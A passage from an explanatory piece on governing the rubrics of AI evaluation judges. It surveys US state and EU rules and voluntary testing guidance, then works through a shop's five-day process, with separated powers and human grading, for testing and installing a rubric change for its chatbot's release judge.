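California and New York require less. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that large developers there must describe how they use outside assessors but do not have to commission an audit. OpenAI supports two other California bills, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

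Europe's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out a single process for assessing those risks and the catastrophic risks covered by California's law. A judge whose scores support that assessment could therefore affect compliance in both Europe and California.

More detailed advice on automated testing is voluntary, so it can't compel a developer to give control of a judge to someone outside the training team. NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments until March 2026 on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which is meant to make tests of language models more valid, transparent and reproducible. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, published advice on designing, running and debugging automated evaluations, including those that a language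 model grades.

### One rubric change at the shop

Suppose customers complain that the shop's chatbot rambles, and the chatbot team wants to add "gets straight to the point" to the release judge's rubric. The shop could divide the five powers like this:

| Power | Holder | Role in this change |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rubric | Chatbot team | Proposes the phrase and explains the complaints |
| Change the judge | Evaluation team | Tests the phrase and installs it only if it passes |
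| Set the bar | Head of customer service | Sets the new pass mark before the next chatbot has a score |
| Approve a release | Release manager | Compares the score with the bar and logs any exception |
| Order a reversion | Head of customer service | Restores the old judge if a trigger agreed in advance occurs |

The head of customer service did not install the new judge or train the chatbot, so she has no work of her own to protect and can order a reversion. The chatbot team can still change its training judges without asking anyone.

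On Monday, the chatbot team proposes its edit, and the evaluation team collects 100 recent questions with two replies to each. On Tuesday, two staff members who don't know about the edit pick the better reply to each question and settle any disagreements. At three minutes a question, this takes each of them five hours.

On Wednesday, the evaluation team runs the judge with both rubrics. Its verdicts match the staff's on 84 questions with the old rubric and 72 with the new one. The edit corrected four verdicts and made 16 correct ones wrong. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. In most of the 16, the verdict now favors a short but incomplete reply. The evaluation team rejects the phrase, and the chatbot team changes it to "leaves out anything the customer doesn't need".

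The chatbot team wrote the new phrase in response to the first 100 questions, so staff grade 100 new ones on Thursday. On Friday, the judge's grades match theirs on 85 questions under the old rubric and 88 under the revised one. The gain could be due to chance, but a large drop in agreement is unlikely, so the evaluation team installs the revised rubric. The shop's saved replies score 0.1 points lower under the revised rubric and rank in almost the same order, so the head of customer service lowers the pass mark from 3.5 to 3.4.

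The change has taken five working days and about 20 hours of staff grading time. A manager who held all five powers could have made the original edit in minutes, and the judge would then have favoured replies that omit the order number.

The delay needn't hold up releases, because the old judge keeps making decisions until Friday. The main drawback is another week with a judge that accepts rambling replies. If the old rubric were letting dangerous replies through, a week would be too long. The shop could then let the new rubric block releases immediately, but not approve any until the test was complete. The Federal Reserve describes a similar compromise for banks, which may use an unvalidated model in an emergency if they limit its use or monitor it more closely.

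A shop that edited its rubric twice a month, with two rounds of grading per edit, would spend about 40 hours a month on grading, or a quarter of one person's working time. Testing both edits together would halve that, but if the judge got worse, the shop would not know which edit was responsible.
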